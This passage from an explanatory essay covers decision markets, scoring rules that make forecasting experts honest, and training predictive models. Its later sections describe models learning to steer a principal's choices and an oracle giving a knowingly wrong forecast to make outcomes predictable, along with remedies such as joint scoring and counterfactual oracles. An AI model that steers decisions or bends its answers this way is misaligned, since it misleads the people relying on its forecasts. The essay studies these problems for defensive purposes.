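In this example, good times have the same probability as coin B, 59 per cent, and a contract is worth $1 in good times and nothing in bad ones, less one cent if the bull goes ahead. If traders believe that the market approves such proposals 70 per cent of the time in good times and 30 per cent in bad, the contract is worth 76 cents given approval and 38 cents given rejection. The market therefore favours the bull by 38 cents, although everyone knows that the bull does harm.

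The post calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the economy while the public pays for the statue. It argues that the expectation of approval sustains itself. Traders with private reasons to expect a strong economy bet on the approval contract because they expect it to count, and their bets make approval more likely.

This could happen, but the post's mathematical model assumes the 70 and 30 per cent rather than deriving them from how people trade. Suppose prices are public and the market is about to close. A trader who sees approval at 76 cents can infer a 77 per cent chance of good times. If she can get the bull rejected by buying rejection contracts at 38 cents, each is worth 77 cents to her, because her purchases don't make the economy worse. The belief is more likely to survive if traders submit bids without seeing one another's, or if they mistake her purchases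 for bad news. The post makes a good case that a market can go wrong this way, but a weaker case that it normally would.

### Many markets, few of which count

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes avoiding the dispute by separating the bets from the decisions they inform. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what taking it would reveal about the world.) The scheme is the same as Dynomight's die roll, but with a smaller chance of a random decision. The principal acts at random only 0.1 per cent of the time, and the bets count only in those cases. The coins then trade at 60 and 59 cents, regardless of what anyone expects to be revealed later.

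A principal who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders must offer $10 million to keep them interested at those odds, because she pays only one time in a thousand. The post suggests that an insurer would take on this risk for about $10,010. The principal could also run 1,000 markets on different questions and announce that one of them, chosen at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in every market, since they could lose it in only one.

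Pooling works well for a trading firm with opinions on hundreds of the questions. It helps an engineer less if he knows a lot about one supplier and nothing about the other 999 questions. He still has a one in a thousand chance of earning anything, and he would need a thousand times his usual stake. Critics in the post's comments point out that he could earn interest on that money elsewhere.

Manipulation is another concern. If a market counts only one time in a thousand, a contractor who stands to gain $1 million from a decision could risk losing almost $1 billion in that market before the expected cost exceeded the gain. The reply is that honest traders would also bet a thousand times as much, because they would earn a thousand times as much from correcting the price. This requires them to have the money or be able to borrow it cheaply. Otherwise, the price may reflect who has the most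 capital.

The principal can give bad ideas a lower chance in the random draw, provided she doesn't use the prices to set that chance. She must also stop people from splitting one action into two almost identical options to double its chance. The scheme covers only actions she controls. For example, one commenter wanted to know whether Apple would win if it sued him, but he couldn't randomize Apple's decision to sue.

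### Who may open a market

Opening a market is a way of asking a question, and traders will learn from the fact that it was asked. Suppose any employee can open a market on whether to keep or replace a supplier, and is more likely to do so if the supplier is fraudulent. When a market opens, traders will think fraud more likely, as the expert did when the auditor asked. The price for keeping the supplier will fall, while the price for replacing it will hardly change.

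If employees open markets because they have noticed something, the company should want traders to take this into account. But a rival supplier could open a market just to cast suspicion on a competitor. If rivals often do this, traders will give less weight to honest employees' warnings, and honest suppliers will still attract undeserved suspicion.

A proposal can also reveal information about the whole organisation. A plan for drastic cuts may suggest that a company is in trouble, which lowers its expected share price whether or not the plan passes. If both prices fall equally, the decision about the plan is unaffected, but the company cannot learn from either price what traders would have expected before the proposal.

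*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines what happens when proposers try to exploit the rule. It considers online organisations that have tradable tokens, somewhat like shares. In its examples, a proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth at least 2 per cent more with it than without it.

In one example, a proposer wants $600,000 for an advertising campaign. There is a 20 per cent chance that a major exchange will join in, making the campaign worth $1.2 million. Otherwise it is worth $100,000, so the organisation would lose $280,000 on average. But if the exchange's decision becomes public during trading, the proposal is more likely to pass when the exchange has joined, and traders price the token accordingly. The campaign is then like coin B, and a proposer can gain by adding uncertainty that will be resolved before the vote.

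A proposer can also buy tokens to hold up the price. Suppose passing a useless $1 million contract would make the token worth 98 cents, and the proposer has to hold its price at $1.02. If he buys 10 million tokens at that price, he overpays by $400,000 but still profits from the contract. Holders who think the contract mildly harmful may not sell to him, because they otherwise want to keep their tokens.

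Leaving out details can help a bad proposal too. Sceptics can't tell whether the proposer is hiding a weakness or a valuable deal that he plans to profit from later, so they may not dare to bet against him. Other proposers can threaten to harm the organisation if it rejects their proposal. Once traders believe the threat, they may correctly judge that paying is better than refusing, and the rule then rewards the person who made the threat.

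One reader replied that traders would punish exploitative proposals more than this analysis allows. When someone asked the organisation behind Kleros, a blockchain project, to hire him for a job that didn't exist, the direct cost would have been perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the organisation's value. The reader would have priced its token 5 to 10 per cent lower if the proposal passed, expecting more such proposals to follow. The answer was that passing the proposal might only reveal that the organisation was already easy to exploit, not make it easier. If so, the extra discount is another selection effect, though here it helps to block a bad proposal.

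The analysis recommends letting people bet against a proposal without owning the token, and settling a random share of the markets on random decisions. Human reviewers are needed to refuse threats and vague proposals. But reviewers can let their own proposals through and block everyone else's, so an organisation that adopted futarchy to avoid trusting a committee would have to trust one again.

### Trials with real grants

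In 2025, the blockchain organisation Optimism tested whether futarchy chose grants better than its usual committee, the Grants Council. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes the design. The markets and the committee each selected five projects, and each project received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The aim was to increase total value locked, the value of the assets people had deposited in applications on Optimism's network. Forecasters traded with play money, and the markets closed on 12 June 2025.

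Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the projects chosen by the markets had the larger increase after about three months. But it also found that growth after a grant seemed to follow from how the projects were already doing. The sample was small, and grants to some projects may have affected others, so Optimism doesn't draw firm conclusions about cause.

The markets may therefore have been good at finding projects that were going to grow anyway. That would be a forecasting success, but it wouldn't mean that the grants did more good, because a fast-growing project can attract high forecasts while needing the money least.

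Forecasters also risked no money of their own. Optimism based their rewards 25 per cent on the size of their play-money profits and 75 per cent on their percentage gain (*Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, 2025). People who share in gains but not in losses have reason to take large gambles. Optimism had to correct the published rankings because its program had read a profit of 790 per cent as 7.9.

Other organisations have followed. The Uniswap Foundation announced an experiment in *Futarchy Meets Governance*, to run alongside Optimism's, and a proposal to GnosisDAO for a pilot listed Kleros and Velora as earlier adopters. A more informative trial would choose some grant recipients by lot from the markets' shortlist and compare them with the shortlisted projects that missed out.

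## Asking for a recommendation, or setting experts against each other

If a company won't let a random draw commit it to threatening a supplier, it can't get strictly honest forecasts for both actions from one expert. It can either hire a second expert or ask the first only to name the action he thinks best and predict that action's result. If it relies on one expert, it does what he recommends and pays him according to his prediction and what happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments make both the recommendation and the prediction honest.

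### Selling the expert shares

Suppose an on-time delivery is worth £100,000 to the company, and the company promises the expert 1 per cent of whatever it gains. He still believes that sending engineers would work with probability 0.6 and threatening to cancel with probability 0.1. He expects £600 if he recommends the engineers and £100 if he recommends the threat. He has good reason to recommend the engineers, but his forecast doesn't affect his pay, so he could say anything about their chances.

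To get an honest forecast as well, the company can sell him shares at a rising price. Each share pays y, the company's gain, which is 1 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it fails. The price starts at zero and rises at a rate of 0.5 per share. He buys until the price reaches 0.6, which is what he thinks a share is worth. By then he has paid 0.36 for 1.2 shares, and the company can read his forecast from the price at which he stopped.

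If he stops at a price of r, he has 2r shares and has paid r², so he receives 2r·y − r². This is the Brier payment with a success bonus that Othman and Sandholm constructed for two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper rule for recommendations works this way, however many outcomes there are. Let m be the gain the expert says he expects, and f(m) the number of shares he gets for saying so. The payment is

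f(m)·(y − m) + ∫₀ᵐ f(t) dt,

plus a constant. The number of shares can't be negative, because an expert who profited from failure would recommend the worst action. It also can't fall as m rises, and if it always rises, only an honest forecast is best. The prices must be the same whatever he recommends, or he would favour the action with the cheaper shares.

The company may have evidence that it doesn't want to show the expert, such as an inspection report. It can ask him what to do given each possible finding, and give him shares that pay out only for the actual finding. It can also pay him an ordinary proper score for predicting what the inspectors found. Because the company asks about every possible finding, its questions don't reveal the actual one.

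### What a recommendation leaves out

As with the success bonus, the company doesn't learn how much better the engineers are than the threat, so if sending them is expensive, the company must subtract the cost from the gain it shares with the expert.

The company can give him a strict reason to be honest only about the expected gain, even for the action it takes. Suppose the order could also arrive a week late, which is worth 0.5. Sending engineers gives a 60 per cent chance of delivery on time and a 40 per cent chance of no delivery. Another plan might give a 20 per cent chance of delivery on time and an 80 per cent chance of delivery a week late. Both plans are worth 0.6 on average.

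If the expert expected more pay from recommending one of these plans, he would still recommend it if it were very slightly worse than the other. A proper rule must therefore give him the same expected pay for both plans, and for every blend of the two forecasts, since each blend is also worth 0.6. This makes the curve G, an honest expert's expected pay, flat between the two forecasts. Along a flat stretch he has no strict reason to be honest, so the company can pay him to reveal the value of 0.6 but not the risk behind it.

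Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem when the expected gains from any two of a company's actions always differ by more than a known amount Δ. The company pays the expert its own gain plus Δ times an ordinary strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1. The extra term is too small to change which action he recommends, but it gives him a strict incentive to report his whole forecast for that action honestly.

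The extra term has to be small enough not to change the expert's recommendation, but a small term gives him little reason to report his probabilities accurately. Suppose the company could also buy from a second supplier, who would certainly deliver a week late. The engineers are worth 0.6 to the company and the second supplier 0.5. A Brier score scaled from 0 to 1 gives an honest expert 1 for the second supplier and an expected 0.76 for the engineers. If the company adds half of this score to its gain, he expects 1.00 from recommending the second supplier and 0.98 from recommending the engineers, so he recommends the worse option. If it adds a twentieth, he expects 0.55 and 0.638, so he recommends the engineers, but he loses only 0.0005 in expectation by reporting their chance of success as 50 per cent instead of 60.

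This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose theorem covers experts who may think two actions equally good. A company that can't rule out close decisions can't use the extra term safely.

### What the shares cost

A share of 1 per cent is enough to make the expert honest about what he already knows, but he needs a larger share if he has to do research first. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much to offer when the company doesn't know what he could find out or what it would cost him. They compare the company's profit with what it would earn if it knew everything and only had to cover his costs.

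For one expert, the profit share with the smallest worst-case loss is one half. Suppose a study would raise profits by £100,000. If it costs the expert £10,000, he does it and the company keeps £50,000 instead of £90,000. If it costs him £60,000, half the gain isn't enough, so he doesn't do it and the company misses a net gain of £40,000. The loss never exceeds £50,000, and no other contract guarantees a smaller maximum loss. With n experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so with three experts the company keeps a quarter.

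Shares at a rising price can also lead the expert to do the wrong research. Under the rule 2r·y − r², he expects to earn 0.36 by honestly recommending the engineers. One study would tell him whether their chance of success is 100 or 20 per cent, which are equally likely, but the threat would be the worse option in either case. Another would tell him which engineers to send, raising the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent. His expected pay rises to 0.52 with the first study and 0.49 with the second, so he prefers the first, even though it can't change what the company does. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, among rules that reward an honest recommendation, only a fixed share never creates this preference. The company therefore has to choose between paying for a forecast and giving the expert the right incentives for research.

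An expert who holds a share in the gains also shares in any losses. An expert who finds out that every option will probably lose money may want to withdraw, and one whom the law protects from large debts can't hold such a share at all. Neither problem arises if the company can always reject every option without losing anything.

### Charging for errors alone

These schemes assume that the company acts on the recommendation or always takes the action with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial rules such as a flat fee, no ordinary scoring rule works for every way of turning forecasts into actions. Suppose a cautious company makes the threat only if the expert gives it at least a 15 per cent chance of working, and otherwise sends engineers. If he honestly says 10 per cent, the company sends engineers and his expected Brier loss is 0.24. If he says 15 per cent,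 the company makes the threat and his expected loss falls to about 0.09, so he lies about the action that the company takes.

Their method of charging the expert only for his estimated error over similar orders works for any decision rule under which an honest forecast of the actions taken exists. It extends to quantities such as the number of days an order is late, where the charge depends on the average distance between the forecast and the results, corrected for the spread of each. If orders are equally likely to be two or six days late, an expert who says so expects a charge of zero, while one who predicts exactly four days expects a charge of 1.

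An expert who pays only for his errors has no incentive either to steer the company or to avoid steering it. If he talks the company into threatening every supplier and forecasts the results honestly, he still expects a charge of zero.

### Two experts and the difference in their scores

Hudson gets more out of two experts who know the same things. Both forecast the result of every action, and the company takes one action. Each expert then receives his own score for that action minus the other's:

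payment to expert 1 = S(r₁, x) − S(r₂, x),

where r₁ and r₂ are their forecasts for the action taken. If that action is easy to predict, both experts score well and the difference between them doesn't change. Neither gains by steering the company towards it.

In Hudson's main version, when the forecasts for an action differ, the company believes the more optimistic one. It then takes the action that looks best. The table shows how this works under the Brier score for the late order, with true chances of 60 per cent for the engineers and 10 per cent for the threat.

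| First expert's forecasts (engineers, threat) | Second expert's forecasts | Action taken | First expert's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | Engineers | 0 |
| 5%, 10% | 60%, 10% | Engineers | −0.30 |
| 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | Threat | 0 |
| 60%, 90% | 60%, 10% | Threat | −0.64 |

If both experts understate the engineers' chances, either can earn 0.30 by telling the truth, because the company will then send the engineers. If one exaggerates the threat's chances, his honest rival profits. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a pair of reports that neither expert can improve on alone), the company takes the action it prefers and both experts forecast its results honestly. Since each expert then expects a net score of zero, the company would have to pay them a separate fee for taking part.

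Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit where extra care would cut a patient's risk of death from 90 to 20 per cent. A single forecaster does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk, but two forecasters who each receive their own score minus the other's have no reason to make that claim.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can do this, so a developer who trains an AI to make accurate forecasts can't expect the right incentives to arise by accident. (With more than two experts, the company subtracts the average of the others' scores.)

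A company may be reluctant to ignore the more pessimistic expert. With two experts, it can average their forecasts instead if it wants to maximise expected utility, but averaging can fail with three. Suppose the engineers really have a 60 per cent chance and the threat 55, but all three experts give the engineers no chance and the threat its true 55. Even if one expert switched to 100 per cent for the engineers and 0 for the threat, the averages would be 33 and 37 per cent, and the company would still make the threat. No expert can therefore profit by being the only one to tell the truth, although Hudson shows that experts who can act together would expose the lie.

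The scores still only loosely constrain forecasts for actions the company does not take. Both experts could say that the threat has a 50 per cent chance and lose nothing. Under the logarithmic score, greatly understating the threat's chances is risky because the rival can exaggerate them to get the threat tested, but here that rules out only forecasts below about 0.02 per cent. If the company is willing to randomise a little, it can get strictly honest forecasts for every action it might take. It can limit the random choice to actions that look acceptable on the experts' own forecasts, whereas with a single expert this limit would create a new reason to lie.

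### When one expert knows more

Hudson's proof assumes that both experts know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the first expert knows them, while the second believes that the engineers have a 50 per cent chance and the threat has a 55 per cent chance. If both report honestly, the company sends the engineers and the first expert expects to gain 0.01. If he lowers his forecast for the engineers to 50 per cent, the second expert's 55 per cent for the threat becomes the highest forecast. The company then makes the threat, and the first expert expects to gain 0.20. He expects to gain most when the company takes the action his rival misjudges most.

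Two copies of the same AI model have much the same information, so the assumption is more plausible for them than for two consultants.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) finds a related limit for rivals who choose actions. A government repeatedly picks a policy, and an opposition names the one it would have picked. Voters see only the results of the government's policies, and each side cares only about winning a test based on an average score. If both sides choose at the same time, a test of this kind can identify the better-informed side in the long run. But with two policies to choose from, no test that does this can also secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and voters could get half by tossing a coin to choose the policy. If one side sees the other's choice first, no test of this kind identifies the better-informed side in general.

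The theorem doesn't apply directly to joint scoring, where the experts state probabilities and the principal makes the decision. But it suggests that competition between unequally informed experts can lead to poor decisions even when the competition shows who knows more.

### A toy experiment

Hudson trained small models in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences chose between actions, favouring those that looked better according to the models' forecasts. During training, each model could learn from how its forecasts changed the principal's choice, which made steering that choice easy to discover.

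Models trained only on their own scores became the most accurate about the action taken. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off early. When models were trained on the difference between their own score and an opponent's, both kinds of accuracy increased and the principal's utility kept rising. Hudson found that this prevented steering both when the opponent was an identical copy and when the two were versions of the model whose predictions differed slightly because parts of the network had been switched off at random.

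A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Training with two slightly different versions reduced the steering faster and further than training against an identical copy, and it also did better than training in which forecasts had no effect on the principal's choice. These results fit the theory, but the opponents were always versions of one model, so we can learn little from them about experts who know very different things.

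### Splitting the work instead

Oesterheld has objected that a simpler arrangement with two experts can achieve much the same result. One expert recommends an action and receives a share of the gain. The other forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. The forecaster can't influence the choice, and the adviser isn't rewarded for recommending an action with a predictable result, so both have reason to be honest even if they know different things.

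Hudson argues against paying an adviser by results because the company must specify what it values, and because the action might change its values or its ability to report them. The reply to the first objection is that the company has to value only the one result it gets, whereas joint scoring requires it to compare complete forecasts for all the actions, which may be much harder and gives the experts more room to mislead it.

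A clear advantage of joint scoring is that it allows for preferences that no average can express. For example, a company might reject any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of bankrupting it, then choose the highest expected gain among the rest. An adviser with a share in the gain would ignore that limit. For a late order, whose value the company knows, splitting the work seems better.

In their work on decision-relevant predictions, Hudson and colleagues try to make forecasts easier to compare by paying experts to show which outcomes matter. Their example is a choice between an old software system and a new one.

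| Outcome | Value | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

On the full forecast, the old system is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 against 7.45 for the new one. But if an expert reports the two kinds of failure as one outcome, and the company treats them as equally likely, the new system looks better, at 7.8 against 7.1 for the old one. Hudson and colleagues prove that no way of paying a single expert can generally ensure that the expert reports the simplest set of outcomes that leaves out nothing important. With two experts, the first earns more for using fewer outcomes, and the second can split them further. If the split changes the decision, the second wins a large sum from the first, so the first combines outcomes only when that doesn't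 affect the decision.

### Experts who care what happens

All the experts so far have cared only about their pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will book a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner and benefits if she books it. Suppose she pays him 1 − (r − x)², where r is the probability of rain he reports and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She books the hall if he reports 40 per cent or more, and the booking is worth 0.1 to him. If he believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent, he expects 0.79 from reporting it truthfully. If he reports 40 per cent instead, he expects 0.78 in payment plus 0.1 from the booking, for a total of 0.88.

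The mayor can solve this by deducting 0.1 from his payment whenever she books the hall. Boutilier proves that a payment makes an interested expert honest exactly when it equals an ordinary proper score minus his own benefit from the decision. Unlike the company with the late order, the mayor can always check the forecast, because she will see whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony.

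The forecaster must also be willing to take part. If he thinks the mayor will book the hall without his advice, she has to pay him enough to leave him at least as well off as if he had said nothing. This costs her little when his stake is small compared with hers, but may not be worth paying when his stake is large.

She also has to know his stake quite precisely. Suppose the hall is really worth 0.12 to him and she deducts only 0.10. He gains 0.02 by tipping the decision, and exaggerating by d lowers his expected score by d². He will therefore exaggerate whenever he believes the chance of rain is between about 26 and 40 per cent. If she multiplies the score by ten, the range narrows to 35.5 to 40 per cent. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and points out that the lies do limited damage near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the two venues.

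### When the stake is secret

If the mayor doesn't know the forecaster's stake, no deduction is right for every stake he might have. With a deduction of 0.1, a forecaster who gains more than that from the hall will sometimes exaggerate the chance of rain, and one who gains less will sometimes understate it. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves that more elaborate payments can't solve this. If the same two stakes are possible at every forecast, and the principal asks only for the forecast, she can guarantee complete honesty only by ignoring the forecast when she acts.

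To see why, suppose two managers have the same forecast of demand, but one would gain 2 if the firm expanded their factory and the other would gain 5. If both are honest, they make the same report, so they face the same payments and the same probability q that the firm will expand. The second manager's expected payoff is therefore 3q higher than the first's. When honesty is each manager's best policy, a slight rise in the forecast changes her expected payoff at a rate that depends only on the difference between her payments after high and low demand. This difference is the same for both managers, so the gap of 3q can't change, and q must be the same at every forecast. The argument works however close the two gains are.

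The firm can avoid this by asking about the stake as well. In Cowgill's example, it gains 1 from expanding if demand turns out high and loses 1 if demand is low. A manager privately knows the probability p of high demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She also knows her own stake θ, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The firm expands if the p and θ she reports add up to at least 1, and charges her 1 if it expands and demand is low. She expects

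θ − (1 − p) = θ + p − 1

from an expansion, so she wants one exactly when the rule allows it, and she has no reason to misreport either number.

For example, a manager with a forecast of 0.7 and a stake of 0.4 expects to gain 0.1 from an expansion. With a stake of 0.2 she would expect to lose 0.1, so the firm doesn't expand, although it would have expected to gain 0.4 before her payment. The firm accepts missing such gains because a lower charge would cost it more on the expansions that do go ahead. On average it earns 1/6, the most it could earn if it already knew her forecast and had to ask only about her stake. But it doesn't learn her exact forecast, because all reports that lead to the same decision also lead to the same payments.

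A manager's secret stake in a decision can be costly to the firm even when it is small. Cowgill repeats the example with $1 million depending on demand and a manager who stands to gain or lose at most $5,000. If the firm used the rule that would be best if it could see her forecast, it would have to pay her about $121,280 extra on average to keep her honest. The best rule without that knowledge reduces this to about $3,950, but it leads to some worse decisions, which cost about $2,900. The firm's expected profit is then $240,663.

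If the firm knew her stake, it could charge her that amount for an expansion, and she would gain nothing by lying. The firm's expected profit would then be about $250,000, so learning her stake is worth about $9,300 to the firm, nearly twice the most she could gain or lose.

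## Whether any payment makes an AI report beliefs that ignore the question

Cowgill's two managers had the same forecast but different stakes, and no payment could keep both honest unless the firm ignored what they said. Payments have a similar limit even when experts have no stake. Suppose the auditor asks three experts her fraud question. Each now thinks there is a 29 per cent chance that the supplier is fraudulent, but they started with different beliefs.

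| Expert | Belief before the question | How likely he thinks she is to ask about a fraudulent supplier, compared with an honest one | Belief given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 20 times as likely | 29% |
| Second | 7.5% | 5 times as likely | 29% |
| Third | 29% | Equally likely | 29% |

She wants their question-independent beliefs, so she would like to hear 2, 7.5 and 29 per cent. If she pays S(r, x) for the answer r, each of them expects

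0.29·S(r, 1) + 0.71·S(r, 0).

This is the same for all three experts, whatever formula she chooses for S. If 2 per cent were the only best answer for the first expert, it would also be the only best answer for the third.

Asking "What did you believe before I asked?" doesn't help, because it doesn't change the expected payment for any answer. Under the Brier score, all three still do best by saying 29 per cent, which is now a lie for the first two.

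### How far the limit reaches

The auditor could base the payment on more than whether there was fraud. Let Z stand for everything she might observe after asking, such as the investigators' report or what happens to other suppliers, and let T(r, z) be the payment for answer r when she observes z. The expert expects

Σ_z P(Z = z | asked)·T(r, z).

His beliefs enter this sum only through P(Z | asked). Two experts who agree on P(Z | asked) will therefore have the same best answers, however far apart their question-independent beliefs are. The same is true of an AI that developers train with rewards, since a reward also depends on the answer and on what the developers later observe.

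The limit is on what payments can enforce. A flat fee leaves the first expert free to say 2 per cent, and many people probably would. But the fee gives him no reason to work out the right number, and an AI trained to maximise its score may be less likely to report it.

To get the earlier belief, the auditor has to rule out all but one row of the table, collect the answer before she asks, or pay according to something the three experts disagree about.

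### Using what the expert knows about the policy

If the auditor picks suppliers at random and the experts trust the draw, they all think she is as likely to ask about a given supplier if it is fraudulent as if it is honest. Only the third row is then possible, and a payment that rewards experts for reporting their belief given the question also rewards them for reporting the belief that ignores it.

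She can also publish an informative policy. If everyone knows that she asks about 60 per cent of frauds and 3 per cent of honest suppliers, only the first row is possible. She can then pay the expert by an ordinary proper score to elicit the 29 per cent, and divide the odds by 20, the ratio of the two rates, to get back to 2 per cent. This works as long as 20 is still the right ratio given what the expert already knew.

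Dividing by the ratio can also magnify small errors. Dividing the odds by 20 turns an answer of 99 per cent into 83 per cent, and an answer of 98 per cent into 71 per cent. Yet an expert who believes 99 per cent and says 98 raises his expected Brier loss by only 0.0001. His expected logarithmic loss would rise by about 0.003, so the logarithmic score suits this purpose better, but the questioner should still be cautious about undoing a large update from an answer close to 0 or 1.

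### Collecting the answer before the question

Suppose the expert writes down a probability for every supplier in January, and the auditor chooses her questions in March. If she scores all the January answers, or a random sample of them, his best answer is 2 per cent for each supplier.

If she scores only the January answers about suppliers she asks about in March, his best January answer is 29 per cent. He has seen no question yet, but he knows she will score 60 per cent of his answers about fraudulent suppliers and 3 per cent of the rest. Collecting answers early therefore doesn't make him report beliefs that ignore the question if a later, informative choice decides which answers count.

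She can pay for both beliefs by scoring the expert's January answer and then scoring a new answer in March. She has to record the January answer and not let him change it, because once she has asked about a supplier, he would like to raise it from 2 per cent to 29. If she waits until March to collect both answers, he will say 29 per cent twice.

In January she can also ask what he would say in March if she asked about the supplier, and what he would say if she didn't. These are conditional forecasts, which she can score when the relevant condition comes about. He would answer 29 and 0.8 per cent. He expects her to ask about 4.14 per cent of suppliers, and

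0.0414 × 0.29 + 0.9586 × 0.0083 = 0.02.

An expert's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs he might hold later, weighted by how likely he is to hold each one. If his answers don't satisfy this rule, he has made a mistake somewhere, and the person questioning him can tell without investigating anyone.

A fresh copy of an AI that has never seen the question can't say anything about a supplier until some text names that supplier, and in practice that text is the question. If a fresh copy is to replace the January step, giving it the complete list of suppliers works better, for the same reason that surveying everyone does.

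### Paying only for the decoys

An expert who is paid only for the real question answers every decoy as if it were real. The auditor can instead pay only for the decoys. Suppose she draws 1 per cent of her suppliers at random, adds the ones she suspects, and shuffles the list. She will investigate and score only the suppliers from the random draw, including any she also suspects.

The list has about 510 names, and the expert believes that each has about a 24 per cent chance of being a fraud. But his answer affects his pay only if the supplier came from the random draw, where the rate of fraud is 2 per cent. His best answer is therefore 2 per cent for every name, including the supplier she is worried about. Selective scoring also made the expert report a number he didn't believe when the auditor scored missed deliveries more often than successful ones, but this time the number is the one she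 wants.

This avoids the limit because the three experts disagree about the scored cases. The first expects 2 per cent of them to be frauds, and the third expects 29 per cent. But the auditor must never let what she learns about the suspected suppliers affect an expert's pay. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she secretly scores those too, his best answer rises to about 10 per cent. He must also be unable to tell which questions are scored. If he can, he has no reason to take care over the suspected suppliers, since he earns nothing for them.

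### What a model learns from selected questions

Developers usually train predictive models by minimising log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. For a question with text q and answer y, the loss is −ln Q(y | q), where Q(y | q) is the probability the model gave to that answer. Across training examples with the same text, the average loss is lowest when Q(y | q) equals the share with answer y. The model therefore learns the probability of the answer given the question's text. That probability reflects how the training examples were produced, including how people chose the questions.

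Suppose the auditor trains a model on her 414 past questions, which are worded identically except for the supplier's name. Fraud occurred in 120 of these cases. A forecast of 29 per cent for every case gives an average loss of 0.60, and a forecast of 2 per cent gives 1.15, so training pushes the model towards 29 per cent. The model cannot learn from this data that the rate among all suppliers is 2 per cent.

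She could add 5,000 questions about randomly drawn suppliers, 100 of whom are frauds. If these are worded like her own questions, the model learns to report 220/5,414, or 4.1 per cent. If her own questions tend to mention a particular invoice and the random ones don't, the model can learn a separate rate for each kind and will report 29 per cent whenever a question mentions an invoice. A long prompt contains many clues of this kind, including the date and the user's earlier messages.

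Inverse-probability weighting can fix this if she knows how likely she is to ask about each kind of case. She divides the weight of each fraudulent case by its probability of being asked about, 0.6, and the weight of each honest case by 0.03. The 120 frauds then count as 200 and the 294 honest suppliers as 9,800, so the model's best answer is 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent.

### When the answer changes the outcome

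A separate problem is that an AI's answer can affect what happens. Suppose a supplier has a 15 per cent chance of going bankrupt next year if nobody publishes a forecast. If the AI publishes a forecast r, banks read it and cut their lending, which raises the chance to 0.15 + 0.25r. A forecast of 20 per cent would be correct once published, and its expected Brier loss is 0.16. But if the AI says 5 per cent, the chance of bankruptcy is 16.25 per cent and the expected loss is 0.149, the lowest possible.

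He gives an answer that he knows will be wrong, because it makes the outcome more predictable. No strictly proper rule prevents this for every way an answer might affect an outcome. The expert who said 29 per cent about fraud, by contrast, believed it. The fraud had either happened or not by the time the auditor asked, so his answer couldn't change it, but her question was still strong evidence. If she asks about bankruptcy at a supplier drawn at random, he learns nothing from the question, but his answer can still do harm.

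Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy for the influence of answers. An oracle here is an AI that can act only by answering questions. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is shut down before anyone reads what it said. If F is the quantity in question, the reward is

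I·S(F, r), where I = 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so the oracle can't gain by manipulating the reader.

They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With the forecast hidden, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With the forecast published, each company earned 70 per cent of its hidden-forecast profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained wrong. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 with the forecast hidden. When that forecast was published, the company earned 7.8, and the only correct forecast would have been 10.5.

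For the design to work, users must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first may then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. They must also be able to check the outcome without having read the answer. For example, an oracle can't learn to say whether a medical treatment works unless someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

### What erasure leaves in place

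The auditor asks about a supplier before anyone knows whether the answer will be erased, so her reasons for asking, and what the question reveals, are the same either way. A counterfactual oracle that knows her policy will therefore still report 29 per cent.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two linked copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the other copy determines the reward. The copies share everything that happens before the answer is read, including whatever made the auditor suspicious, and differ only in what follows from reading it.

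She could extend the design so that a machine also picks the question at random whenever the answer will be erased. The oracle would then earn rewards only for random questions with unread answers. This is the same as rewarding it only for the decoys, and it removes the evidence in the question and the influence of the answer, as long as the oracle can't tell which kind of question it faces.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the oracle's model of the world, so users never lose a real answer. A designer could edit that model further, so that a coin toss decides what the auditor asks. In Pearl's notation, the oracle would then report P(E | do(asked)), which equals P(E) because asking about a fraud doesn't cause it. But the edit wouldn't correct errors in the model, so a model trained only on the auditor's 414 questions would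 still have the wrong rate of fraud.

### An assumption that the reader knows is false

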